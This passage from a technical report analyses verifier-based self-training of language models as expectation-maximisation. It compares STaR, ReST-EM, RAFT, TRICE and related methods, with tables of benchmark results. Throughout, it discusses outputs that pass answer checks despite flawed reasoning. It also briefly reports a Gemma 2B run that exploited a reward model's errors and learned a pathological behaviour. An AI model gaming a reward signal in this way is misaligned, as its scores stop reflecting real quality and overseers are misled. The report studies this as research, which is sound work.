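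| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only at about 30. By the end of training, GRPO and RLOO had driven most training problems to a pass rate near 0 or near 1, while MaxRL kept a broad spread of pass rates.

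The MaxRL paper also reports training an image classifier from scratch, where the log objective can be computed exactly. A random guess among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, and expected-reward training barely improved on that. MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood with 1,024 or more samples per image. Starting from such a low pass rate favours the logarithm, and the paper warns that expected reward may have failed because the classifier was trained from scratch.

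They trained larger models, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than that of both the original model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons.

In mazes, a path that reaches the goal is a valid solution, so these gains are real. On the mathematics problems, only the final answer is checked, so lucky guesses can raise pass@k when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model with more varied answers gains from this even if its reasoning is no better. Luck helps less with majority voting, which takes the most common answer among thousands of attempts. By that measure, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL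 model scored 14.0% on a harder set called BeyondAIME, against 7.0% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, it scored 26.7% against 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora et al., 2026) extends the method to graded rewards by averaging the log-probability of exceeding each possible reward threshold. With a pass/fail reward, this average reduces to log P.

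### Hard prompts and the share of flawed positives

Extra weight on hard prompts is attractive if their passing outputs are sound. Suppose instead that, on the hard prompt, the model produces a valid solution with probability 0.01, a flawed positive with probability 0.04 and a wrong output with probability 0.95. On the easy prompt, the probabilities are still 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. Flawed positives then make up one fifth of the passing outputs on the easy prompt and four fifths on the hard one.

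A larger share of the passing outputs is flawed on the hard prompt because the model so rarely produces a valid solution to it. This can happen even when the verifier is no worse on that prompt. Here its false positive rate α is 0.04/0.99, about 4%, on the hard prompt and 6% on the easy one.

If the trainer keeps every pass, the training weights are proportional to the four probabilities 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04, and the flawed share is (0.05 + 0.04)/0.30, or 30%. Per-prompt normalisation gives both prompts the same total weight, which raises the flawed share to 50%, the average of 20% and 80%.

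| Share of training weight | Easy, valid | Easy, flawed | Hard, valid | Hard, flawed | All flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every pass | 66.7% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Per-prompt normalisation | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Normalisation triples the weight of the valid solution to the hard prompt, which is its purpose, and it triples the weight of the flawed ones too. With a limited budget the flawed share lies in between, and more sampling increases it:

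| Attempts per prompt, M | Weight of easy prompt | Weight of hard prompt | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 42% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 49% |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In this example, a trainer who draws more samples to approximate the E-step better will therefore train on a larger proportion of flawed reasoning. GRPO's idealised weighting gives a proportion in the same range. When its expected update is written as a weighted average over passing outputs, about 37% of the weight falls on outputs with flawed reasoning.

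The effect reverses when the easier prompts have the larger share of flawed passes. Suppose a yes/no question passes 50% of the time, with 0.45 from guessing and 0.05 from sound reasoning, while a numerical problem passes 10% of the time, with 0.09 valid and 0.01 flawed. Keeping every pass gives a flawed share of 0.46/0.60, or 77%, and normalisation reduces it to 50%. The better objective therefore depends on how the share of flawed passes varies with the pass rate, which can't be determined from the verdicts alone. Guu and colleagues compared the two objectives in 2017 for models that turn sentences into programs and can reach the right answer with a wrong program.

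### When a round can lower the pass rate

The proof that EM never lowers the likelihood carries over to pass rates. For one prompt, with θ_k the parameters that produced the samples and θ_(k+1) the parameters after the M-step,

log P_(k+1) ≥ bound(q*, θ_(k+1)) ≥ bound(q*, θ_k) = log P_k.

The first step holds because the bound never exceeds log P, and the last holds because the E-step made the two equal at θ_k. The middle step holds as long as the M-step does not reduce the average log-probability of outputs drawn from q*.

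With many prompts, the guarantee covers only the objective set by how accepted outputs are counted across prompts. Keeping every pass ensures that the mean of P does not fall, but the mean of log P still can. If the easy prompt's pass rate rises from 0.25 to 0.60 while the hard one's falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the mean of P roughly doubles and the mean of log P falls. Neither objective's guarantee extends to individual prompts or to prompts outside the training set.

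The guarantee can still hold if the M-step takes only a few gradient steps. A small enough step from θ_k along the full gradient raises the average log-probability, which is all generalised EM requires. A step that is too large can lower the average, as can a step computed from a small batch that over-represents some prompts, since it may reduce the log-probability on the others.

Early stopping is similarly harmless if training starts from θ_k and stops at a point where the kept outputs are more probable than they were at the start. Singh and colleagues, however, start every M-step from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting to the task, and continue only while the reward improves on a validation set. The starting point would not matter if the M-step found the best possible parameters, but with early stopping it does. Suppose the original model passes 25% of the time and the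 latest one 60%. Fine-tuning the original on the latest model's passing outputs might reach 50% and then stop improving, which is worse than the latest model. The proof doesn't rule this out, because nothing shows that the new parameters fit q* better than θ_k did. Singh and colleagues state their guarantee of steady improvement for exact E- and M-steps, but the M-step in their practical algorithm is not exact.

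Finite sampling also breaks the chain of inequalities, even when the M-step fits its data well. The middle inequality concerns the average over q*, but training uses only a few draws from it. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely passing outputs, each with probability 0.025, and only one of them was kept for training. An update that raises its probability from 0.025 to 0.10 looks like an improvement. But if the other nine follow a different approach and the same update makes their probabilities negligible, the pass rate falls from 0.25 to about 0.10. With more samples from the prompt, the kept outputs would probably have included some of those nine, and the loss would have reflected their drop in probability. If every attempt at a prompt failed, the training data contains no outputs for it, so the loss can't reflect any fall in its pass rate.

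Even an M-step that meets every condition guarantees only that outputs pass more often. On the easy prompt, suppose an update lowers the probability of valid solutions from 0.20 to 0.15 and raises that of flawed positives from 0.05 to 0.60, without changing the relative probabilities within each class. The average log-probability of outputs from q* rises by 0.27, so the update is a generalised M-step. The pass rate triples from 0.25 to 0.75, but the probability of a valid solution falls by a quarter. An exact fit to q* would have given 80% valid solutions and 20% flawed positives. The probability of valid solutions can fall because flawed positives may be easier to learn with a limited network or a short training run.

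### What the failing outputs could add

Filtering discards 75% of the outputs for the easy prompt and 95% of those for the hard one, after the trainer has paid to generate them. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, show how to use them within the EM framework. They start from the fact that an output passes exactly when it doesn't fail. Let p_k be the model that wrote the samples, P its pass rate on the prompt, and E_fail the average over its failing outputs. Replacing v by 1 minus the indicator of failure gives

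P · E_q*[log p_θ] = −KL(p_k‖p_θ) − (1 − P) · E_fail[log p_θ] + constant.

The left side is the usual M-step objective, weighted by P. The right side has no separate term for passing outputs. Optimising it means making failing outputs less probable while staying close to the model that wrote them.

The divergence term, KL(p_k‖p_θ), is essential because the log-probability of a failing output has no lower limit. Without the term, training can keep reducing that log-probability forever, and the probability removed can end up anywhere, including on nonsense. The term penalises the model for lowering the probability of any output that p_k could produce. Failing outputs are subject to both pressures, which cancel at the optimum and leave them with zero probability, while passing outputs are subject only to the pressure to keep their probability.

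Dividing the right side by 1 − P gives the divergence a coefficient of 1/(1 − P), which is at least 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace this coefficient with one constant for all prompts, and their results are consistent with the algebra. When they trained simulated robots on rejected actions alone, learning required a constant above 1 and could quickly collapse without the divergence term. Their default for this setting was 2, which is the value of 1/(1 − P) when half the samples fail. In most of their experiments, they labelled two of every four samples as rejected. Training on accepted samples alone worked with or without the divergence term.

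Their full method adds the usual fine-tuning term for accepted outputs to the term for rejected ones, and it needs only a label for each output. DPO (direct preference optimisation), a widely used way of training on human preferences, needs pairs, each with a better and a worse output for the same prompt. Sampling with a pass/fail verifier often doesn't produce such a pair. With four attempts per prompt, the easy prompt yields at least one pass and one fail about 68% of the time, and the hard one about 19%. Their method can use every sample from both prompts. But when all the attempts at a prompt fail, training on them only makes those outputs less likely, and the probability they lose may or may not go to outputs that pass.

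In one experiment, discarding failures greatly reduced the reward. A robot arm learned to stack objects from recorded episodes of mixed quality. Imitating all the data gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted actions gave 27. Imitating all the data while also training against the rejected actions gave 77, and adding the accepted actions to that gave 93. According to the paper, the dataset was built to make the effect strong, so the result shows that failures can carry a lot of information, but not how much they carry in typical language-model training.

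Their language-model experiment is closer to this report's subject, although it used a learned reward model instead of a pass/fail check. They sampled four responses to each prompt from Gemma 2B, a small language model, and labelled the two with the highest rewards as accepted and the others as rejected. Training on both labels raised the reward faster than training on either alone, but it also exploited the reward model's errors fastest. Partway through training, the model learned a pathological behaviour and did worse when GPT-4 compared its responses with the original model's.

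Training against rejected outputs does not help with flawed positives, because the verifier accepted those. It also makes the verifier's false negatives a bigger concern. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the cookie solution that ended in "half a dozen", but its sound arithmetic can still become more probable because the passing solutions share it. Training against that solution makes the arithmetic less probable along with the badly formatted answer, since the loss covers every token.

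## STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ReST-EM and expert iteration compared as EM

The published methods nearly all use ordinary fine-tuning as their M-step. They differ mainly in where the training outputs come from. An exact E-step draws them from q*, the model conditioned on passing. Suppose a method draws them from some other distribution q̃ that also contains only passing outputs. The lower bound is then log P(x) − KL(q̃‖q*), which no longer touches log P(x), and an M-step that raises it guarantees only that

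log P_(k+1) ≥ log P_k − KL(q̃‖q*).

The further q̃ is from q*, the more the pass rate can fall without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is only a lower bound, so a method with a large divergence from q* may still improve faster than exact EM.

### Search as a stronger E-step

Singh and colleagues interpret expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues developed for Hex, as a form of EM. The tree search is the E-step, and training the network to imitate the search's moves is the M-step. The network guides the search, which explores many continuations of a position and so chooses better moves than the network would alone.

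A search could in principle carry out the E-step exactly. Let V(s) be the probability that the current model passes if it continues from the partial output s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that t is the next token is

q*(t|s) = p_θ(t|s) · V(s followed by t) / V(s).

When we multiply these over a whole output, every V cancels except the first, which is P(x), and the last, which is v(x, y). The product is q*(y). A search with access to V could therefore sample from q* without discarding any outputs.

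Game-playing searches usually go beyond this and concentrate on the moves they rate highest. Suppose a model begins a solution with A 90% of the time and passes on 10% of those attempts, and begins with B the other 10% of the time and passes on 60% of those. Its pass rate is 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, so q* begins with A in 60% of cases and with B in 40%. A search that picks the better opening always begins with B. If the M-step changed only the model's choice of opening, imitating q* would raise the pass rate to 0.30, while imitating the search would depart from EM and raise it to 0.60. When V comes from an answer check, however, lucky passes count along with sound ones, so a search finds more of both.

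Singh and colleagues used plain sampling and left search with language models to future work. They cite a 2022 method by Huang and colleagues as one step in that direction. It samples several solutions to a problem and uses the majority answer in place of a stored one, so agreement among the model's samples serves as the verifier. STaR doesn't use search either. Zelikman and colleagues describe its answer check as a fixed expert, whereas in expert iteration the expert improves along with the network.

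### STaR's single greedy output

In each round of STaR, the model generates one output per problem, choosing the most probable token at every step. If the answer is right, the output enters the training set. If it is wrong, the model generates another output with the correct answer in its prompt, a stage called rationalisation. The M-step then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the correct outputs from both stages.

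Greedy decoding replaces the posterior with a single output, so each prompt contributes either that output, if it passes, or nothing. Suppose a model starts the cookie problem by multiplying 45% of the time, which always leads to the right answer, and by adding 55% of the time, which never does. Sampling would pass in almost half of the attempts, but the greedy output would always fail. If the percentages were reversed, the greedy output would always pass. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, argue that greedy decoding deviates from EM and severely biases training across prompts of different difficulty.

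Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 made their GPT-J models (6 billion parameters) worse. It produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, sampled from a medium-sized PaLM 2 model at a temperature of 1. They also saw right answers with wrong reasoning, but performance still improved on most tasks, which they attributed partly to the stronger model. The case for greedy decoding may therefore apply mostly to weak models.

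Greedy decoding also works badly with a long M-step. When Phan and colleagues ran STaR on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests, the final training loss per rationale was below 0.01 on 19 of them. At a loss of 0.01, the model assigns the whole rationale a probability of about 99%, so the next greedy pass returns the same texts and the new round adds almost nothing. Most of these tasks had only about 150 training examples. Zelikman and colleagues used short M-steps, starting with 40 training steps and adding 20% each round.

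Without rationalisation, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy to 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning on the answers alone. On GSM8K, the two methods scored 10.1% and 5.8%. The GSM8K run of STaR used a quarter of the training problems, because the model never solved the rest.

### One round, small batches or several large rounds

Sampling several outputs per prompt brings the E-step much closer to q*. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in the narrow sense, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023 for GSM8K, samples solutions at a nonzero temperature, keeps those with the right answer and fine-tunes once. Singh and colleagues describe it as a single round of their own method. RFT improved accuracy on GSM8K, but by less for larger models.

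A single round can use many samples, but they all come from the original model. To test whether this matters, Singh and colleagues collected three times the usual number of solutions per MATH problem from PaLM 2-L, the largest model in their study, and fine-tuned once. The fine-tuned model scored 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The extra samples improved the estimate of the first posterior, while later rounds drew samples from better posteriors. The differences in score are small, though, and come from single training runs.

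Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) in 2023. It alternates the two steps over small batches of prompts, sampling several outputs for each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. With a pass/fail reward, all passing outputs tie for the highest reward, so choosing one of them at random gives a draw from q*. A prompt whose attempts all fail has to be left out, because even its highest-reward output is a failure.

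This correspondence does not hold for graded rewards. If half of a model's outputs receive a reward of 0.9 and half receive 0.8, weighting them by reward gives the better half 53% of the training weight. Training only on the best of every eight outputs gives it 99.6%, and this share depends on the number drawn.

Small batches keep the samples close to what the current model would generate, but they require constant switching between generation and training. Yao and colleagues used a variant called RAFT++, which takes several gradient steps per batch and adjusts for how the model has changed since it generated the samples. RAFT++ raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 23.4% to 49.1%, level with GRPO. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, RAFT++ reached 36.4% and GRPO reached 38.1%.

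ReST-EM works through the whole training set in each round. Singh and colleagues applied it to PaLM 2 models, using the 7,500 MATH problems and 2,342 introductory problems from APPS. On MATH, PaLM 2-S gained 5.9 percentage points and the larger PaLM 2-L gained 6.3. On APPS, PaLM 2-S*, a version for code, gained 5.6 points and PaLM 2-L gained 6.4. The larger model gained slightly more on both datasets, in contrast to RFT's results on GSM8K.

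Most of the improvement on MATH came in the first round, and on APPS the second round made test performance worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly, which is compatible with the test results because EM's guarantee concerns only the training prompts. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as MATH.

The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L still produced different solutions to the same problem. Its pass@k was higher than the original model's for every k tested, though the gap was usually largest at k = 1. With majority voting over 64 samples, it scored 48.8% on MATH, compared with 44.0% for the original.

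### Restarting or continuing

STaR and ReST-EM both restart the M-step from the pretrained model, while many later methods continue from the latest model. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two choices on six datasets, using Qwen 2.5 3B for GSM8K and Llama 3.2 3B for the other five.

| Test accuracy (%) | STaR, restarting | STaR, continuing | ReST-EM, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
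| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 53.4 | 94.2 | 53.4 |
| ANLI (textual inference) | 61.0 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 71.0 | 71.5 | 75.0 |

Continuing training rather than restarting improved STaR on all six datasets and raised its average from 67.5% to 75.9%. Most of that gain came from CLadder, and the average gain over the other five datasets was under two points. ReST-EM's average was only about one point higher than that of STaR with restarts, although ReST-EM drew 11 samples per problem and STaR drew at most two.

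Singh and colleagues restarted for a different reason. In their comparison on APPS, continuing from the last round worked about as well on the training task, but restarting transferred much better to HumanEval, a separate programming test. Koh and colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained on, so their results do not contradict this. Continuing also fits the EM proof better, because the M-step then starts from the parameters that produced the samples.

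### Rationalisation as a biased proposal

STaR handles prompts that yield no passing output through rationalisation, in which the model writes its reasoning with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The answer check discards any output that still reaches a different answer. The trainer then removes the hint, so the model trains as if it had produced the reasoning unaided.

Sampling rationales from a prompt that includes the correct answer a* differs from sampling from the posterior, as Yao and colleagues note. The posterior covers the rationales that the model writes without a hint, restricted to those that end in a*. The hinted distribution, q(z|x, a*), covers whatever the model writes after seeing a*. Filtering the hinted rationales leaves only those that pass, but does not give them their posterior probabilities.

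The correction is an importance weight. Let z include the sentence that states the answer, so that z alone settles whether the output passes. Each passing rationale then needs the weight

w(z) = p_θ(z|x) / q(z|x, a*).

Multiplying the hinted probability q(z|x, a*) by w(z) gives p_θ(z|x), and normalising over the passing rationales gives q*. This works as long as the hinted model can produce every passing rationale that the unaided model can.

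On the hard prompt from the last section, the unaided model writes a valid solution with probability 0.01 and a flawed positive with probability 0.04. Suppose almost all the flawed positives come from errors that happen to cancel. In the rest, which have a total probability of 0.001, the reasoning leads to a different answer but the model states the right one anyway. Once it has seen the answer, the model might do this most of the time.

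| Output | Unaided | With the answer shown | Share after filtering | Weight w | Share after filtering and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solution | 0.010 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Errors that cancel | 0.039 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.26 | 78% |
| Right answer pasted onto wrong reasoning | 0.001 | 0.70 | 78% | 0.0014 | 2% |
| Wrong answer | 0.950 | 0.10 | 0 | – | 0 |

Leaving out the weight multiplies each rationale's share by a factor proportional to 1/w = q(z|x, a*)/p_θ(z|x). This factor is largest for the reasoning the model is least likely to produce unaided. Pasted answers make up 2% of the posterior but 78% of the unweighted training data. The M-step then trains the model to produce them without a hint, so they become more common in the next round's ordinary samples too.

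The EM guarantee is very weak in this example. If the relative probabilities within each row are the same with and without the hint, KL(q̃‖q*) is about 2.5. The prompt's pass rate is 5% before the M-step, and the guarantee ensures only that it won't fall below 0.4%.

Weighting restores the posterior, but the posterior doesn't necessarily contain better reasoning. In the last column of the table, 80% of the training data is still flawed. Suppose instead that the hint helped the model find the right method, so that it wrote valid solutions with probability 0.70 and pasted answers with probability 0.05. The filtered data would be 78% valid without weights but only 20% valid with correct weights, because the unaided model rarely writes those solutions. Rationalisation can therefore be better or worse than exact EM, depending on how the model uses the answer.

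Zelikman and colleagues recognised that the hinted model acts as an alternative proposal distribution and suggested that it might be better for finding rationales, but they did not apply importance weights.

### Why the weights are hard to use

Phan and colleagues trained a second model, called a guide, to write rationales given the correct answer, and weighted its samples by the ratio above. The training sometimes produced rationales of zero length. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, and when the two models assign different probabilities to the tokens, most of these ratios are slightly below 1. If the typical ratio were 0.97, a rationale of 20 tokens would have a weight of about 0.54 and one of 100 tokens about 0.05, so the shorter one would count about eleven times as much, whatever its quality. Rare tokens with very high ratios balance this on average, but a small sample usually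 contains none of them.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented empty rationales, but the guide then learned to copy the unaided model's reasoning almost exactly and paste the correct answer at the end, regardless of the reasoning. In one run, the divergence between the two models was about 0.6 up to the final answer and 42.5 after that. Exact weights would make such samples negligible. In practice, trainers normalise the weights over a few samples, so if every sample has a pasted answer, those samples still share all the weight.

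Other methods keep the answer-conditioned model and try to control the mismatch. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) trains a separate model with answer hints and uses a form of the KL divergence chosen to prevent collapse. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) draws some rationales with the answer and some without it, and uses importance weights in its KL estimates to account for the difference.

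### Where showing the answer helps

STaR's results with rationalisation vary by task. On addition problems, the model wrote out each digit and carry. Without rationalisation, it learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could handle shorter ones. With rationalisation, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. This format makes it difficult for the model to paste the given answer after wrong working, since wrong working usually led to a wrong answer, though less reliably when the model had seen the answer.

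On CommonsenseQA, rationalisation added 8.5% of the training problems and raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K it added only 0.5%, or about 37 problems, and accuracy went from 10.1% to 10.7%. The GSM8K run with rationalisation lasted ten rounds longer, so the extra rounds may explain even that small gain.

Later work on mathematics is more negative about rationalisation. Singh and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments it substantially increased the number of solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. Yao and colleagues report much the same from their own preliminary tests. Koh and colleagues switched rationalisation off for both of their mathematics datasets because it made results meaningfully worse.

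Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on different tasks. Their method, prompt posterior sampling, always shows the model the correct answer, even when the model could have found it alone. It keeps the outputs that match the answer and trains the model on them without the answer in the prompt. They call the surrounding loop filtered EM. Each round draws one output per question and continues training from the latest model. They ran the loop for five rounds in their experiments.

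The first task was to predict the scores from 0 to 4 that people gave to chatbot responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset, on five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The second was to predict scores from 1 to 7 for summaries of Reddit posts, on four qualities. Lee and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These are some of their results:

| Test accuracy (%) | Before training | Rejection sampling, one attempt | STaR | Answer always shown |
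|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response correctness, Qwen 3B | 28.4 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Response verbosity, Llama 8B | 24.5 | 51.6 | 64.4 | 66.1 |
| Response coherence, Llama 3B | 26.5 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| Summary coherence, Qwen 7B | 5.1 | 5.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |

Always showing the answer did best in 22 of 25 comparisons on chatbot responses and 15 of 20 on summaries. Its advantage over STaR was often slight, with a median of 0.8 points on chatbot responses. The paper's significance tests treat these comparisons as independent, although they share models and texts. The advantage over rejection sampling was much larger, and it remained in a further test on Qwen 3B when rejection sampling used three or five attempts.

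The answer reveals more about how to reason in these tasks than it does in mathematics. A model told that a person rated a response 1 out of 4 for correctness knows to look for errors, which affects the whole evaluation. It would learn little about which quantities to multiply from being told that each person eats 6 cookies. The models also began with little idea of how people use these scales, so their unaided samples rarely passed. Lee and colleagues chose the tasks for these two properties, and do not expect the final answer to help much in complex mathematics.

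A valid solution is also harder to define when the answer is a person's opinion. An arithmetic error is an error whatever answer follows it, but a score of 4 may need only a plausible argument. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of the scores, and their only evidence about reasoning quality is one worked example. Part of the gain might come from learning which scores people give most often. On summary coherence, the five models began between 5% and 17% accuracy and all finished between 73% and 77%, as one would expect if this effect were large.

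Other experiments with training data from outside the model also give mixed results. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-L on one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH problems, the model's own solutions worked better than human-written ones. They suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would normally write. But PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own, perhaps because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

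### TRICE: keeping an old rationale when the new one fails

Phan and colleagues' main method, TRICE, uses the hint only to get started. For each problem it stores one rationale, which changes as training goes on:

1. Before training, a model that can see the correct answer writes a first rationale for every problem.
2. At each training step, the current model attempts a batch of problems without the hint, once each.
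3. If a new attempt reaches the right answer, it replaces the stored rationale. Otherwise the stored one stays.
4. The trainer updates the model on the stored rationales that have right answers, skipping problems that have none yet, and moves on to another batch.

This is a Markov chain, because each stored rationale depends only on the previous one and the new attempt. The replacement rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general recipe for sampling from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. Given a stored rationale z and a new one z′ drawn from a proposal distribution r, the recipe accepts z′ with probability

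min{1, [p_θ(z′|x) v(z′) / r(z′)] / [p_θ(z|x) v(z) / r(z)]},

where v(z) is the verdict on z. TRICE proposes from the unaided model, so r equals p_θ and cancels. If the stored rationale passes, the acceptance probability is simply v(z′), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

If the model stayed fixed, the effect of the hint would fade at a rate we can calculate. An attempt passes with probability P(x), and a passing attempt is an exact draw from q*. After k attempts, the stored rationale therefore has the distribution

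(1 − P)^k · g + [1 − (1 − P)^k] · q*,

where g is the distribution of the passing rationales written with the hint. At a pass rate of 0.25, a hinted rationale has a 10% chance of surviving eight attempts. At 0.05, it has a 66% chance. So the bias lasts longest on the hard prompts, where hints matter most. Because the model is also changing, a rationale that has survived for a long time may no longer be typical of what the model writes. But every problem with a stored passing rationale contributes to each update that includes it, even when the latest attempt fails.

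TRICE also learns from failed attempts, using a control variate, a quantity with an average of zero that reduces the noise in an estimate. The average of ∇log p_θ(z′|x) over the model's own attempts z′ is zero, so subtracting a multiple b of it leaves the expected update unchanged. TRICE sets b close to the share of attempts that currently pass. If b is 0.8, a new passing rationale gets a weight of 0.2. When an attempt fails, the stored rationale gets its full weight and the failed one gets a weight of −0.8. As the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training problems, the noise in the updates approaches zero.

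Phan and colleagues tested this with prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. Except where noted in the table, TRICE started from worked examples the model had generated itself.

| Accuracy with greedy decoding (%) | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers without reasoning | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
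| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE without control variate | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |
| TRICE, starting from supplied worked examples | 77.7 | 76.7 |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both benchmarks. It also beat rejection sampling on BIG-Bench Hard, but rejection sampling had the highest score on GSM8K. Rejection sampling led there again with majority voting over 40 samples, scoring 87.0% against 82.3% for TRICE (86.6% from the supplied examples). The paper's claim that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling therefore holds for only one of the two benchmarks, although TRICE reached high training accuracy on GSM8K sooner for the same amount of compute.

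By the end, TRICE had a rationale with the correct final answer for about 99% of the training problems, while STaR had one for 80% on GSM8K and 92% on BIG-Bench Hard. The paper calls these rationales valid, but it does not formally evaluate their reasoning.

### Choosing how many samples each prompt gets

Rejection sampling usually gives every prompt the same number of attempts. Yao and colleagues instead choose the numbers that make the M-step's gradient least noisy. Let n(x) be the number of attempts at prompt x, and G(x) the typical size of the gradient from one of its passing outputs. The prompt yields about n(x)P(x) passes, so the variance of the total gradient is at most

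Σ_x G(x)² / [n(x) P(x)].

For a fixed total number of attempts, the sum is smallest when one more attempt on any prompt would reduce it by the same amount, which happens when n(x) is proportional to G(x)/√P(x).

Suppose the easy and hard prompts, with pass rates of 0.25 and 0.05, have gradients of the same size and share 64 attempts. The rule gives about 20 attempts to the easy prompt and 44 to the hard one, which yields 4.9 and 2.2 passes on average, compared with 8 and 1.6 under an even split. The variance bound is 13% lower than with the even split. If the hard prompt's gradients were less than about 45% as large as the easy one's, it would get fewer attempts despite its lower pass rate.

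Unmodified, the rule would give most of the attempts to prompts the model almost never solves, including any whose stored answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore replace √P with √(P + c/P^(κ−1)), where c is positive and κ is at least 2. With c = 0.01 and κ = 2, for example, the number of attempts peaks at a pass rate of 10% and falls towards zero as the pass rate drops further. They estimate P and G from a few pilot samples per prompt and update the allocation every ten training steps.

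They added this to RAFT++ and trained two Qwen2.5-Math models. On the smaller model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 39.6%, and the same change to GRPO raised it from 38.1% to 40.4%. The new allocation also reached a given accuracy two to four times sooner on this model, measured in training updates, which exclude the computation for the pilot samples. On the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy with RAFT++ stayed at 49.1%.

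Favouring hard prompts can select more passing outputs with flawed reasoning. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o to inspect 100 passing outputs per method on four datasets, and found that favouring hard prompts increased the rate of these flawed positives by 9% on average. Their method, AdaSTaR, prefers problems it has not attempted recently and, among those, the ones with the lowest pass rate, but repeats more easy problems while the model is weak. It averaged 77.8% over six datasets, compared with 75.9% for continuing STaR. Without the extra easy problems, the average fell to 68.3%, and CLadder accounted for about three quarters of that drop.

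### The methods side by side

The results in this table come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | E-step | M-step | Main departure from exact EM | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Tree search guided by the network | Imitate the search | Search favours the best moves over the posterior | Developed for Hex |
| STaR | One greedy output, then a hinted one if it fails | Restart from the pretrained model | Greedy choice; hinted outputs lack weights | GPT-J: 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, 10.7% on GSM8K |
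| RFT | Several samples, filtered | Fine-tune once | Stops after one round | Gains on GSM8K that shrink with model size |
| RAFT | Best of several samples, in small batches | Continue from the latest model | Few samples; graded rewards change the target | RAFT++, Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 23.4% to 49.1% on five benchmarks |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 samples, filtered, at most ten kept | Restart from the pretrained model | Sharpened sampling; restart weakens the guarantee | PaLM 2-L: up 6.3 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS |
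| TRICE | One new attempt, or the stored rationale if it fails | Small updates to a tuned prompt | Stored rationales can be out of date | PaLM 2-M: 74.7% on GSM8K, 72.8% on BIG-Bench Hard |
| Filtered EM with prompt posterior sampling | One output with the answer shown, filtered | Continue from the latest model | Hinted outputs lack weights | Best in 37 of 45 comparisons on rating tasks |
| RAFT++ with variance-based allocation | More samples where gradients are large and passes rare | Continue from the latest model | Nearly unsolvable prompts get few samples | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: 36.4% to 39.6%; no clear gain at 7B |

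## How often accepted outputs are wrong or wrongly reasoned

All of these methods train on outputs that pass the verifier, including any that are invalid. Invalid outputs pass for several reasons, and a fix for one often doesn't address the others.

### Where false positives come from

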